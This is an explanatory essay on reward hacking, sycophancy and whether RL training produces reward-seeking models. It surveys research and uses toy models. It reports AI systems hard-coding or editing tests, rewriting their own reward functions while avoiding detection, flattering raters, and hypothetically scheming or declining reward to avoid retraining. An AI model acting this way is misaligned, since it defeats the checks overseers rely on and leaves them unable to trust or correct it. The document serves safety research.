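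Training on more comparisons reduced the difference between the reward models based on Llama and Gemma. In experiments with 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons, about 100,000 were needed to largely remove it. In a further test, the same number did not close the gap between reward models based on Qwen and those based on either Llama or Gemma. These differences probably persist because few comparisons depend on whether love matters more than freedom, so training does little to change how the network scores love and freedom.

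When the policy comes from the same family as the reward model, the two biases can add up. If a base policy writes "Freedom" twice as often as "Love", and the reward model's inherited bias gives "Freedom" an extra 0.5 of reward, the ideal policy at $\beta = 2$ writes "Freedom" 5.4 times as often as "Love". The KL penalty doesn't prevent this, because it pulls the policy towards a base policy with the same bias. One-word answers are a narrow test, however, and Christian and colleagues did not train policies against their reward models to see how much of the bias would appear in longer text.

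### Which features carry over to new situations?

Feedback often doesn't show which feature of a success earned the reward. If an agent always earns its reward by reaching a red cross, it could learn to seek red things, crosses or only red crosses. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 small agents with PPO to find coloured shapes in mazes. Twelve agents trained on a single goal, and the other 96 trained on one goal and then a second. The researchers placed each agent in 276 new kinds of maze, each with a different pair of objects, and recorded which object it reached first.

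The choices were surprisingly consistent. A single score per object, fitted to three-quarters of an agent's choices, correctly predicted which object the agent would favour in about 90% of the remaining pairs. Shape usually influenced the choices more than colour did. Crosses had the strongest effect and black the weakest, perhaps because the maze walls were also black.

The agents tended to keep the values they learned in the first stage, even when the second goal shared no feature with the first. When the goals did share a feature, the agents came to value that feature more and learned less about the new one. For example, an agent that already seeks crosses can succeed at finding black crosses without learning to value black.

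Brown and Young explain these patterns with a simplified policy gradient that acts on ten hidden variables instead of millions of weights. A matrix $S$, fitted to the agents' choices, describes how easily they learn each feature and how much they confuse one feature with another. If all values start at zero, training on a goal with features $\phi$ gives another object, with features $\phi'$, this fraction of the goal's value:

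$$\frac{\phi' \cdot S S^{T} \phi}{\lVert S^{T}\phi \rVert^2}$$

With the fitted numbers, training on a red cross gives a blue cross 63% of the goal's value and a red ring 25%. After training on a red diamond, a red ring gets 47%, more than the 42% for a blue diamond. The agents showed the same pattern, generalising mainly by shape after training on the red cross and by colour after training on the red diamond.

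To test how much training history mattered, the researchers added agents that had trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze, which brought the total to 298. The model's average prediction error was 0.151, compared with 0.368 for random guessing. The error rose to 0.204 when the model used only the last stage of training, and to 0.153 when it used every stage but ignored their order. Earlier goals mattered a good deal, but their order mattered little overall, although swapping two goals that shared a feature could noticeably change the result. Each agent trained only once, so some differences between individual agents may be due to chance.

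### Architecture, starting weights or data?

These studies give good evidence that the starting weights affect what a model learns from feedback, but almost none about the separate effect of architecture. Christian and colleagues held the comparisons and training settings fixed, so the remaining gap must come from the starting models. But Llama and Gemma differ in size, vocabulary and pretraining data as well as architecture. Brown and Young attribute the preference for shape to the kind of image-processing network they used, in line with earlier research, but they used the same network throughout and so could not compare it with another kind.

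*Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) varied more factors together than the other studies discussed here. It trained two starting models (Qwen and Llama) on two feedback datasets with two methods (DPO and PPO). It tested all eight combinations on situations such as telling a friend what you thought of their disappointing cake, and estimated how much weight each model gave to being informative, being kind and appearing to be both. The largest shifts came in the first quarter of training, and the choice of starting model seemed to matter more than the dataset or the method. However, the comparison probably understates the role of feedback, because the same public reward model scored the answers in every PPO run, regardless of dataset.

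The evidence about data is better. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that what a model reads about AI during pretraining affects how well aligned it is, and that later training weakens this effect but doesn't remove it. Data used after pretraining can matter too. Hermes 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct have the same architecture and started from the same pretrained weights, but they came to give in to users on different questions.

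## How does this differ from reward hacking?

Researchers often classify flattery, padding and persuasive errors as reward hacking. *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting reward hacking, uses the term both for a model that agrees with a user's mistake and for one that overwrites the code that grades it. Both models get a high score they don't deserve, but the two behaviours require different preventive measures. Whether sycophancy counts as reward hacking depends on the definition.

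### Definitions based on the outcome

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives the broadest definition of reward hacking, which covers any solution that satisfies the formal objective in some literal sense but not the designer's intent. A cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess might close its eyes. One rewarded for using more bleach, because bleach use normally goes along with cleaning, might pour bleach down the drain. An agent that plays board games might tamper with the sensor that counts its score. The definition doesn't depend on what causes the behaviour, so sycophancy qualifies whenever training rewards agreement and the developers wanted accuracy.

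Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Let $J(\pi)$ be a policy's average reward. A proxy and a true reward are hackable if the available policies include some $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

Switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. In one of their examples, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning just the attic scores higher than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, even though the owner would prefer those two rooms clean. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal is possible, as long as the robot doesn't choose which rooms to clean at random.

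Reversals become possible again when the robot can act at random. A robot that always cleans the kitchen, and cleans the attic 90% of the time, has a proxy reward of 0.9 and a true reward of 1.9. A robot that always cleans only the attic has a higher proxy reward, 1, but a lower true reward, also 1. Skalse and colleagues prove that when policies can use any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant.

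A language model's policy is a probability distribution over answers, so even a reward model that ranks every answer correctly can be hackable. Suppose three answers have true rewards of 3, 2 and 0, and the reward model scores them 3, 1 and 0. A policy that always gives the middle answer has a true reward of 2 and a proxy reward of 1. A policy that splits its answers evenly between the best and the worst has a higher proxy reward, 1.5, but a lower true reward, also 1.5. By this standard almost every reward model is hackable. Hackability therefore means only that optimisation could do harm, and we can't use it to determine whether a particular training run did.

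*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking for a particular trained policy. The proxy must correlate positively with the true reward across the behaviour of the base policy. This excludes the exact opposite of the true reward, which nobody would choose as a proxy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns a lower true reward than the base policy. In a traffic simulation, for example, higher average speed normally means shorter journeys. A policy trained to raise average speed used self-driving cars to block the on-ramps of a motorway, so traffic already on the motorway flowed freely while the cars behind them waited.

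Laidlaw and colleagues also applied the definition to RLHF, with a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. Training on the proxy with no KL penalty for moving away from the base policy lowered the true reward from 16.37 to 9.16, which counts as reward hacking. Training on the same proxy with the best KL penalty setting raised the true reward from 16.37 to 16.81, so it wasn't reward hacking.

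They also prove a guarantee that depends on the correlation $r$ between proxy and true reward. If gains are in standard deviations under the base policy, then

$$\text{true gain} \;\geq\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

Here $\chi^2$ measures distance from the base policy, and it grows much faster than KL divergence when an unlikely answer becomes common. If $r = 0.8$, a proxy gain of 1 at $\chi^2 = 1$ guarantees a true gain of at least 0.5. If the same proxy gain requires $\chi^2 = 4$, the lower bound on the true gain falls to −0.25, which no longer rules out reward hacking.

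Sycophancy often falls outside this definition. Suppose training raises true quality by 1 on the 90% of prompts where the user is right and lowers it by 3 on the other 10%, where the model now agrees with the user's mistake. Average quality rises by 0.6, so the definition doesn't count this as reward hacking. Looking only at prompts where the user is wrong doesn't help. If the model can only agree with the user or correct them, and the reward model scores agreement higher even though correction is better, then reward and true quality have a correlation of −1 on those prompts and the reward model no longer qualifies as a proxy. The definition fits a collapse in overall quality better than it fits one bad habit in a model that has otherwise improved.

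### Gaming the task or pursuing the reward

These definitions don't specify what the model is trying to do, if anything. Used broadly, "reward hacking" covers two different possibilities. In specification gaming, a model finds an unintended way to produce outputs that score well, such as writing the expected answers to unit tests into a program. In reward optimisation, it tries to increase the reward signal for its own sake, even if that meant leaving the task undone.

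DeepMind (2020) attributes specification gaming to a badly specified task, not to a flaw in the learning algorithm. An algorithm that finds a strange way to earn reward is working as intended, and a better algorithm may find even stranger ways to earn it.

Reward tampering, in which a system changes the process that computes its reward, doesn't prove that the system is optimising for reward, although it looks like the clearest sign of it. *Honesty to Subterfuge* (McKee-Reid et al., 2024) reports that GPT-4o-mini learned to edit its own reward function in an experiment, and describes this as an extreme form of specification gaming. Skalse and colleagues also regard the boundary between tampering and other ways of gaming a reward as imprecise, because a reward function could in principle penalise tampering like any other unwanted action.

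*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking, which means acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards. A model may always skip difficult tests because training reinforced that narrow habit, without ever reasoning about reward. Reward-seeking may also produce good behaviour, if the model expects it to score highly.

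### Four ways to earn a high score

For models trained on feedback, it is more useful to ask where a high score comes from. The table separates four possibilities.

| Source of the high score | Examples | What would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsed approval: raters approve, and would still approve on reflection | Welcome encouragement; agreement with a correct claim; a longer answer that explains more | Raters still approve after they have more time, the relevant facts and a chance to see the consequences |
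| Mistaken approval: raters approve, but wouldn't on reflection | Flattery that harms the user's judgement; agreement with a false belief; padding that seems thorough | Ordinary raters approve, but better-informed raters don't |
| Scoring error: the reward model or automatic check gives a high score to something raters would reject | Gibberish that scores well; padding that raters find tedious; hard-coded test answers | Ordinary raters reject the output when they see it, or a reader of the code finds the shortcut |
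| Interference: the model acts on the reward process itself | Reward tampering, such as rewriting the tests or the grading code | File records show the change, and an untouched copy of the grader gives a lower score |

Flattery and padding can belong in several rows. For a reward model, we can measure how much of the problem lies in each by comparing three approval rates for the same pair of answers: the rate the reward model predicts, the rate among ordinary raters, and the rate among raters who have had time to check. Then

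$$\text{predicted} - \text{reflective} = (\text{predicted} - \text{ordinary}) + (\text{ordinary} - \text{reflective})$$

A reward model can overrate an answer because it mispredicts what raters will choose (scoring error) or because raters choose an answer they would reject on closer reading (mistaken approval). Suppose the reward model predicts that a padded answer will beat a concise one 75% of the time. Hurried raters choose the padded answer 60% of the time, but only 45% of the time after reading both closely. Scoring error and mistaken approval then each account for 15 points of the 30-point gap. Fixing the reward model alone would still leave padding with an advantage, because hurried raters would still choose it 60% of the time.

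The same trick may fool a reward model, a person or both. *HARVE* (2026) lists padding a legal answer with Latin maxims as a reward hack. A lawyer would probably recognise the padding, but a crowdworker might mistake it for expertise.

Gibberish that scores well is easier to classify as reward hacking, because no rater would knowingly approve it. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) notes that most known reward hacking involves meaningful text, but it also cites work in which structured nonsense disrupted an evaluator's template and earned even trivial models high scores.

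Programming tasks can separate scoring errors from interference. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave AI agents programming problems in an environment where they could hard-code the test cases or edit the test files. Hard-coding exploits the narrowness of the tests but leaves the grading process intact, whereas editing the test files changes the grading. The paper compared three ways of catching such behaviour: tests hidden from the agent, a language model as judge, and a check for edited test files. The judge was highly effective in clear cases, and the hidden tests added very little.

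Sycophancy needs a different kind of test. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends changing the user's stated position, using questions with known answers, and measuring agreement separately from correctness. These tests show whether a model is sycophantic, but not whether the raters or the reward model made it so. Finding that out requires showing the same answers to ordinary and better-informed raters.

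The tests in the table also don't show why a model interferes with its grader. To investigate this, Højmark and colleagues train two copies of a model to hold opposite beliefs about what the grader rewards. For each copy, the user or developer wants the opposite of what the grader rewards. If each copy does what it believes the grader rewards, the behaviour depends on that belief and not just on a fixed habit.

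### Is sycophancy reward hacking?

Weng (2024), in *Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, counts a model's behaviour as reward hacking whether it exploits the gap between what people want and what raters approve, or the gap between that approval and the reward model's prediction of it. She discusses sycophancy and convincing errors in the same section as overoptimisation, and treats reward tampering as another form of hacking.

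Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, take the same position in a survey. They define the proxy gap as

$$\Delta(x,y) = r^*(x,y) - \tilde{r}(x,y)$$

where $r^*$ is the true objective and $\tilde{r}$ is the proxy. Reward hacking occurs when optimisation shifts probability towards answers that score highly on the proxy but are worse on the true objective. They argue that squeezing many human values into one number loses information, and that features such as politeness and length survive because they are easy to measure. Verbosity, sycophancy, invented reasoning and tampering are then different ways of exploiting the same gap.

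Some researchers use the term "reward hacking" even when the developer deliberately rewarded the behaviour. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model in medical conversations, with a reward that partly favoured sycophancy. It calls the result reward hacking, as it does when the model overwrites tests in a coding task.

Shapira and colleagues disagree, arguing that sycophancy comes from what raters prefer, not from a reward model's failure to learn it. If raters prefer agreement, a reward model that scores it higher has learned what the comparisons contain. They treat reward hacking as a separate complication that can alter the effect of the raters' bias. They view verifiable rewards differently, because a unit test is supposed to track correctness. If it favours the wrong behaviour, someone has specified it badly. *Rater State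 Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) also assumes that reward models learn raters' biases and that optimisation amplifies them, but it studies biases that come from changes in the raters' state.

The two sides mostly disagree about what standard to judge the reward model by. A reward for flattery is an error if the standard is what people would want on reflection, but it may be perfectly accurate if the standard is what raters chose. Lambert's lecture *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation* combines the two views. It calls sycophancy the clearest current case of overoptimisation, but traces it to comparisons that give too much weight to supportive and confident answers. It also lists three sources of error from a 2023 talk by John Schulman: the reward model can't fit the preferences perfectly, it overfits its training data, or the policy is trained too hard against it. A developer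 could fix the first two and still reward flattery, because neither comes from the raters' choices.

The choice between these views matters when a developer tries to fix the problem. Suppose a prompt contains a false belief, and hurried raters choose agreement 60% of the time, but well-informed raters choose it only 30% of the time. The base policy agrees 30% of the time, and the optimisation strength is $\beta = 5$. If all agreeing answers have one score and all corrections another, the ideal solution gives these results:

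| Reward model | Reward tilt towards agreement | Agreement after optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Overestimates the hurried raters' preference | +1.00 | 98% |
| Predicts the hurried raters perfectly | +0.41 | 76% |
| Mistakenly favours correction | −0.20 | 14% |
| Predicts the well-informed raters perfectly | −0.85 | 0.6% |

If the original reward model overestimated the raters' preference for agreement, a more accurate one helps, but agreement still rises from the base policy's 30% to 76%. If it mistakenly favoured correction, predicting the hurried raters more accurately raises agreement from 14% to 76%. More comparisons from the same raters would have the same effect, since they teach the reward model to predict the same preference. To reduce agreement below the base policy's rate reliably, the developer needs feedback that reflects better judgement. Weaker optimisation limits the damage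 from either kind of error, but also reduces the improvement on other prompts.

The evidence doesn't support putting all sycophancy in one category. Shapira and colleagues measured tilts towards agreement in public reward models, but nobody asked people to compare the same answers, so the tilts could reflect raters' preferences, errors by the reward models or both. Raters showed a modest preference for inappropriate agreement in HH-RLHF and almost none in Community Alignment. The experiments on neutral comparisons showed that preference training can make a model give in more often even when the chosen answers usually correct the user. That result can't be accurate learning of a preference for agreement, because the labels contained no such preference.

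### Does the model intend to exploit the reward?

Calling sycophancy reward hacking is useful because it keeps attention on what people want. A high score from a reward model, a hurried rater or a unit test doesn't guarantee good behaviour. Amodei and colleagues also argue that bad objectives have general causes and aren't just mistakes by individual designers. One cause is that the reward depends on an incomplete view of the world. The robot with its eyes closed and the agent that hides its error messages both benefit from this.

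Mild and severe forms of hacking may also be connected. Weng describes an experiment by Denison and colleagues (2024), who trained a model on a series of tasks that began with political sycophancy and allowed increasingly serious exploits. The model sometimes went on to rewrite its own reward function, though it did this and avoided detection in fewer than one in 1,000 attempts. The result suggests that one kind of hacking can make another more likely, but not that ordinary flattery usually leads to tampering.

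The word "hacking" can also suggest that a model knows what its developers want and looks for a way around it. Wang and colleagues write that training can teach a model to "treat the evaluator as a target to game", and that a policy can learn to pander to an AI judge. *RH-Detect* defines sycophancy partly as "optimizing for approval rather than accuracy". Training on human ratings optimises for approval, but this doesn't show that the trained model has approval as a goal. A model that has learned to agree whenever a user sounds confident would give the same answers without representing anyone's approval.

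Best-of-$N$ selection shows that optimisation can increase sycophancy without giving the model a new intention. In the test by Shapira and colleagues, the language model's weights never changed, so it couldn't have learned to exploit anything. Where sycophancy rose, the reward model had selected more of the agreeing answers that the language model already wrote. Training changes the weights and could create a model that pursues approval, but a rise in sycophancy alone isn't evidence that this has happened.

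Even a tendency to cheat on tests can change without any change in reward. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write two sets of fictional documents about reward hacking, one encouraging it and the other discouraging it. The researchers fine-tuned pretrained models on one set or the other and tested them before any further training. Reward hacking rose or fell as a result, and the difference often persisted through later training. The documents may have led the models to think about reward or merely given them a pattern to imitate, and we can't tell which from how often a model hacks its reward.

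## Is there reason to expect a model that pursues reward?

Textbooks usually describe reinforcement learning as teaching an agent to maximise reward. Many AI safety researchers therefore expected that a sufficiently capable agent would come to pursue reward itself, and might try to take control of whatever computes it. The researcher Alex Turner disputed this in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*. Few people now argue that training on reward produces reward-seeking by definition, but researchers still disagree about which kinds of training make it likely.

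### Turner's argument

Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it earns a lot of reward and reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. For example, a trainer might press a button to reward a robot for putting rubbish in a bin. The robot is a reward optimiser if it would abandon the rubbish whenever it could press the button itself. It could meet this definition without representing reward internally.

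The argument starts from the fact that, in policy-gradient training, reward sets the size and direction of each change to the network's weights. If a robot is trained to pick up rubbish, its successful attempts probably come from computations such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. Training therefore strengthens those computations, but it strengthens thoughts about reward only if they already influence what the robot does. Turner suggests calling reward a "cognition-updater", since nobody would assume that an agent wants its cognition updated.

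Suppose the robot later learns that pressing the button triggers an update. It can now predict that pressing would make it press again, but this prediction alone gives it no motive to press. If it cares about clearing rubbish, it has a reason not to press, because pressing would lead it to clear less. Turner's colleague Quintin Pope adds that the robot might still want control of the button to protect its values, but that would be seeking power, not reward.

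Turner argues that selecting agents for earning reward doesn't necessarily produce agents that want reward, just as evolution selected people for spreading their genes but mostly didn't give them that goal. Selection for reward also favours pursuing anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then seeking reward, the goal or red objects works equally well.

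Some algorithms are proven to find the policy with the highest reward. Value iteration, for example, keeps a table of how valuable each situation is and repeatedly passes value back from each situation to the ones that lead to it, so even a distant source of huge reward eventually attracts the agent. But the proof assumes that the algorithm covers every situation, and a real robot that tried every action would soon destroy itself. If a policy never tries pressing a button that gives it reward, training can't reinforce pressing it.

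Turner also concludes from this that a reward function is better understood as a schedule of reinforcement, rather than as a list of what the trained agent values, and that developers should judge it by the computations it builds.

Turner's argument shows that a model can be selected by reward without wanting it, but it is a weaker reason to think reward-seeking unlikely. When asked why an agent wouldn't think about reward early in training, Turner asks why it wouldn't think about the blue wall of the room. But unlike thinking about the wall, thinking about how its grader works can help the agent choose well, especially on an unfamiliar task.

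### When reward could become the goal

The most direct reply is that training often rewards something other than the intended task. If the trainer watches through a camera, hiding rubbish behind the sofa may earn as much reward as putting it in the bin, with less effort. A robot that predicts what the trainer will reward can find this shortcut, whereas one that is trying to get the rubbish into the bin will not take it. Selection then favours the first robot. Turner's example of the red object avoids this problem because it assumes that the goal and the reward always coincide.

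A different reply concerns model-based agents, which predict the results of several actions and choose the one with the highest predicted reward. Suppose such an agent predicts a reward of 1 for binning the rubbish and 10 for pressing the button. It presses the button the first time it compares the two, even if training never reinforced thoughts about buttons, because its designers programmed it to search for reward. However, it maximises its own prediction of reward. If its predictor was trained only on examples in which rubbish went into a bin, it may have learned to predict reward for binned rubbish and none for pressing the button. Turner originally expected the essay's main lessons to hold for model-based agents too, but a note added in September 2023 limits the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, such as PPO.

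A model-free method can also produce a network that contains its own learning algorithm. For example, a network might be trained on thousands of short games, each with two slot machines. One machine pays out 90% of the time and the other 10%, and the better machine changes at random from game to game. Always choosing the left machine wins half the time. A network that receives each result as input, repeats a choice that paid out and switches after one that didn't will win about 82% of the time in long games. Training therefore favours a network that responds to its rewards and acts to get more of them.

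This network does pursue reward, but only in the form of payouts it can observe, which may differ from the number that updates its weights. A coding agent is in a similar position when it runs tests, reads the results and revises its program until the tests pass. It may have learned to pursue passing tests but not the score that training later computes from them.

### What pretraining changes

Turner's original scepticism also relied on the order in which an agent learns things. People come to value their friends and interests long before they hear about the brain's reward system. A robot trained from scratch would likewise learn to handle rubbish before it could represent its own training, so it would already have other values by the time it understood reward.

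Language models can learn about reward before reinforcement learning begins, because pretraining text includes explanations of reinforcement learning, stories about machines that cheat their graders and a great deal of advice on passing exams. A model can then reason about its reward from the start of reinforcement learning, and training can strengthen that reasoning if it helps the model succeed. Turner wrote in the 2022 essay that he had not yet analysed what pretraining would change. He has since withdrawn the argument from timing and now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022.

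Turner gives two further reasons for the change. Pretraining may teach a model that clever AIs always chase reward, and a model that sees itself as a clever AI might imitate them. Instructions also turned out to be an easy way to give language models new priorities, so a developer could probably create a reward optimiser on purpose.

Turner still predicts that standard reinforcement learning won't spontaneously produce a model that pursues reward. To refute this, a model would have to choose reward over completing the task more than 70% of the time across varied tasks, without any training or instructions aimed at that result. It would also have to try to influence the reward signal itself, not just find an easy way to pass the tests. A model could fall short of this demanding standard and still base many of its decisions on what its grader rewards.

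Knowing about reward matters only if the model acts on that knowledge in some of its training attempts. According to *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety*, exploration determines which motivations the reward function ever evaluates.

### Selection among motivations

The behavioural selection model of 2025 combines these considerations. It describes a language model's actions as the result of many computations, called cognitive patterns, and can be used to predict which patterns gain influence during training. Some patterns are motivations, which favour actions expected to bring about a particular result. Calling a pattern a motivation is a way to predict behaviour and doesn't necessarily mean that the network contains a separate desire.

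How far a motivation spreads depends on how much reward the resulting behaviour earns and how likely the motivation was before training. The ideal solution of the KL-penalised objective shows roughly how these combine. Suppose 98% of a coding model's attempts come from wanting correct code and 2% from wanting a high score. A tenth of the tests are wrong, so correct code earns an average reward of 0.9, while score-seeking also satisfies the wrong tests and earns 1. If each motivation always earns its average reward, the odds of score-seeking grow by a factor of $e^{0.1\beta}$. Score-seeking rises from 2% of attempts to 13% at $\beta = 20$ and to 75% at $\beta = 50$.

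The intended motivation is therefore at a disadvantage whenever the reward is flawed, but it can persist if it starts far enough ahead or training stops soon enough. The framework's analogy is Bayesian inference, in which a hypothesis that fits the evidence less well can still be more probable because its prior was higher.

The same framework shows why earning the maximum reward doesn't reveal a model's motivation. The model could be motivated by reward, by something that requires reward, or by any combination of narrower goals that together produce the rewarded behaviour. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* uses "fitness-seeking" for the motivations closest to selection itself, which are seeking reward, reinforcement or influence once the model is deployed. It argues that there is no particular reason to think reward-seeking is the most likely of these. The table compares these motivations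 with two others that can do equally well in training.

| Motivation | What the model pursues | Where its behaviour would differ |
|---|---|---|
| Seeking reward on the episode | The total reward for the current task | It would take a high reward now even if developers then withdrew it |
| Seeking return on the action | The later reward credited to one particular action | It would ignore other actions' rewards when they conflict with its own |
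| Seeking influence in deployment | Continuing to shape what the deployed model does | It would give up reward to avoid being retrained or withdrawn |
| Scheming | A long-term goal that being deployed would help it reach | It would stop seeking reward if another route to the goal looked better |
| A patchwork of motivations | Different things in different situations, such as passing tests in code and approval in chat | It could behave unpredictably where none of its habits applies |

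The difference between seeking an episode's total reward and seeking an action's return depends on how training assigns credit. If a single reward comes at the end, with no discounting, every action gets the same credit and models with the first two motivations behave identically. If each step of delay halves a reward's weight, a reward of 1 now counts for more than a reward of 1.8 one step later, which counts as 0.9. A model seeking return on the action would take the 1, while one seeking total reward would wait for the 1.8.

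A model that seeks influence is harder to detect than one that seeks reward. Redwood Research describes an "honest test" in which developers truthfully offer a model full control of its own training inside a sealed environment. A model that cares only about current reward should accept and set its reward to the maximum, though it may suspect a trick. A model that wants to be deployed should decline, since accepting would reveal a problem. If developers then train against the models that accepted, they may select for models that decline because they want to be deployed.

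All five motivations can earn the same reward, so predicting which one appears depends on how likely each was beforehand. Scheming has many possible versions, because almost any long-term goal would make deployment useful to the model. But it needs an extra step of reasoning from the goal to the reward, and training may gradually remove that step if the conclusion is always to seek reward. Narrow habits are quick and need no such reasoning, but a model needs a lot of them. Nobody knows how to weigh these considerations, so the framework is more useful for identifying which motivations remain possible than for estimating how probable each one is.

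Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that current misbehaviour, though still somewhat incoherent, increasingly resembles fitness-seeking. Its examples include hard-coding test cases, training on test data and playing down problems. But *Fitness-Seekers* does not count rote habits, such as hard-coding the answers to faulty tests, as fitness-seeking, and a collection of such habits could produce all three examples. Evidence for fitness-seeking would have to show that the model changes its behaviour when the route to a high score changes.

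### Why variety could favour a general strategy

A model trained on one type of task can earn full reward with a habit that fits that task. With many types of task, it would need a different habit for each, whereas working out what the grader will reward could help with all of them. *Physics of RL* (2026) uses a mathematical toy model to examine when this advantage is large enough for reward-seeking to become dominant.

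The toy model divides attempts at a task into those where the policy reasons about getting reward and those where it follows a narrow habit instead. Both approaches can eventually reach perfect performance, and each improves faster the more often the policy uses it. In a single environment, reward-seeking can come to dominate if it starts out more successful and the narrow habit improves too slowly to catch up. It can also dominate from an equal start if it has an advantage in learnability, meaning that it improves much faster.

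When a policy trains in several environments, progress in one can carry over to others. A policy that learns to think about the grader in a coding task may also do so in a maths task. *Physics of RL* shows that when all environments are alike, the equations have the same form as for a single environment, but the learning rates increase with the number of environments. More variety then favours whichever route transfers better.

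A simplified case with made-up numbers shows how strong this effect can be. Let $p$ be the share of attempts that involve reward-seeking, starting at 1%, and let $z$ be its log-odds. Reward-seeking attempts succeed 70% of the time in every environment. Other attempts start at 50%, and practice in an environment gradually closes the gap there. There are $N$ environments, and a tenth of each update to $z$ carries over to every other environment. With ordinary policy gradient,

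$$\frac{dz}{dt} = p(1-p)\;\times\; 0.2\,e^{-t/50} \;\times\; \big[1 + 0.1(N-1)\big]$$

Here $t$ is the amount of training in each environment. The middle factor is the remaining gap in success, and the last factor adds updates from the other environments. Over a long run, the gap in one environment contributes $0.2 \times 50 = 10$ units of pressure towards reward-seeking. Going from 1% to 50% takes about 108 units, as in the earlier policy-gradient table, so a single environment is far from enough. With 100 environments, the pressure is $10 \times 10.9 = 109$, which is just enough.

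| Number of environments | Final share of reward-seeking, if training continues until every gap closes | Final share, if total training is fixed at 10,000 units |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 50 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 100 | 55% | 10% |
| 200 | 99% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 98% |

The last column matters because more environments usually mean less practice in each. With 200 environments, each habit gets only 50 units of practice, so it remains worse than reward-seeking for the whole run, while reward-seeking gains from updates in all 200. Spreading the same training across more environments therefore increases reward-seeking, although the total pressure towards it levels off once there are so many environments that the habits barely improve.

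The share of attempts that seek reward at the start matters as much as the variety of environments. If reward-seeking begins at 10%, five environments are enough for it to reach half of all attempts. If it begins at 0.1%, about 1,000 are needed. Below a starting share of about 1%, each tenfold reduction in that share requires about ten times as many environments, which gives a nearly straight line when both axes are logarithmic. *Physics of RL* also found such lines, including in simulations where the environments differed in difficulty and in how similar they were to one another.

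The conclusion depends heavily on how well habits transfer between environments. If they transferred as well as reward-seeking does, the gaps in this simplified case would close faster by the same factor that the pressure grows, so the pressure would stay at 10 units however many environments were added. As a reader of *Physics of RL* points out, arithmetic also generalises across many tasks, and it isn't reward-seeking. Training on varied environments favours general strategies, which include honest competence as well as reward-seeking.

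The toy model also leaves out links between the two routes. A policy that gets better at programming should be able to use that skill whether or not it thinks about the grader. *Physics of RL* notes that if reward-seeking attempts could draw on ordinary skills, reward-seeking would win more easily. Another reader suggests a correction in the opposite direction, a penalty for the extra reasoning, because a model that already knows how to do the task gains little by also thinking about its reward. The proposed next step is to build small language models with known skill gaps and test whether the equations predict how they change.

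### Measuring the pressures

Apollo Research has since developed Trait Selection Decomposition (TSD) with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. TSD, published on 3 December 2026, quantifies the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning, so that researchers can test arguments they have so far made mostly in words. Teun van der Weij and colleagues tested the framework on several training pipelines and models. Such measurements could help test the hypothesis in *Physics of RL* that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely.

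The simplified case shows why it would help to separate these pressures. With 100 environments, only 10 of the 109 units of pressure on any one environment come from its own rewards, and the other 99 come from rewards in the other environments. A developer who examined each environment alone would see almost no tendency towards reward-seeking and could wrongly conclude that the whole set was safe. Changing the rewards in a single environment would also do little to prevent reward-seeking there.

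Current training is varied compared with these examples. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) describes reinforcement learning for agents across about a million environments. But what earns reward may vary less than the environments do. If most of them use unit tests, answer keys or one of a few AI judges, a model could earn nearly all the reward with a small set of separate motivations, one for each type of grader. Training with verifiable rewards also doesn't always produce the predicted rise in reward-seeking. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) found no such rise in the open Olmo 3 model.

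### From automatic graders to human ratings

Most of these arguments were made with automatic graders in mind. *Physics of RL* assumes that the model can work out what the reward function rewards, and a coding agent that reads its tests can often do so almost exactly. Thinking about the grader is less useful when the grader is human, because the rating comes after the answer, from a person the model may know nothing about, and another person might have rated the same answer differently.

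Suppose a habit of writing clear, agreeable answers wins 65% of comparisons, and a model that reasons carefully about the raters' tastes wins 70%. The gap is 5 points instead of the 20 in the example above. If nothing else changes, it takes more than 400 environments for reward-seeking to reach half of all attempts, instead of about 100.

Habits that please raters also transfer unusually well. Agreement, confidence and length can raise the score on almost any prompt, whereas a shortcut for one programming test may be useless for the next. Under a single reward model, these habits could spread across topics as easily as a general strategy of seeking approval, so variety in the training tasks would no longer favour reward-seeking. For ordinary RLHF, then, these models give more reason to expect broad habits of flattery than deliberate pursuit of the score.

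The training method also matters. PPO could reinforce reasoning about a rater whenever the policy produces it, but DPO could directly reinforce such reasoning only if it already appeared in the fixed set of answers used for training.

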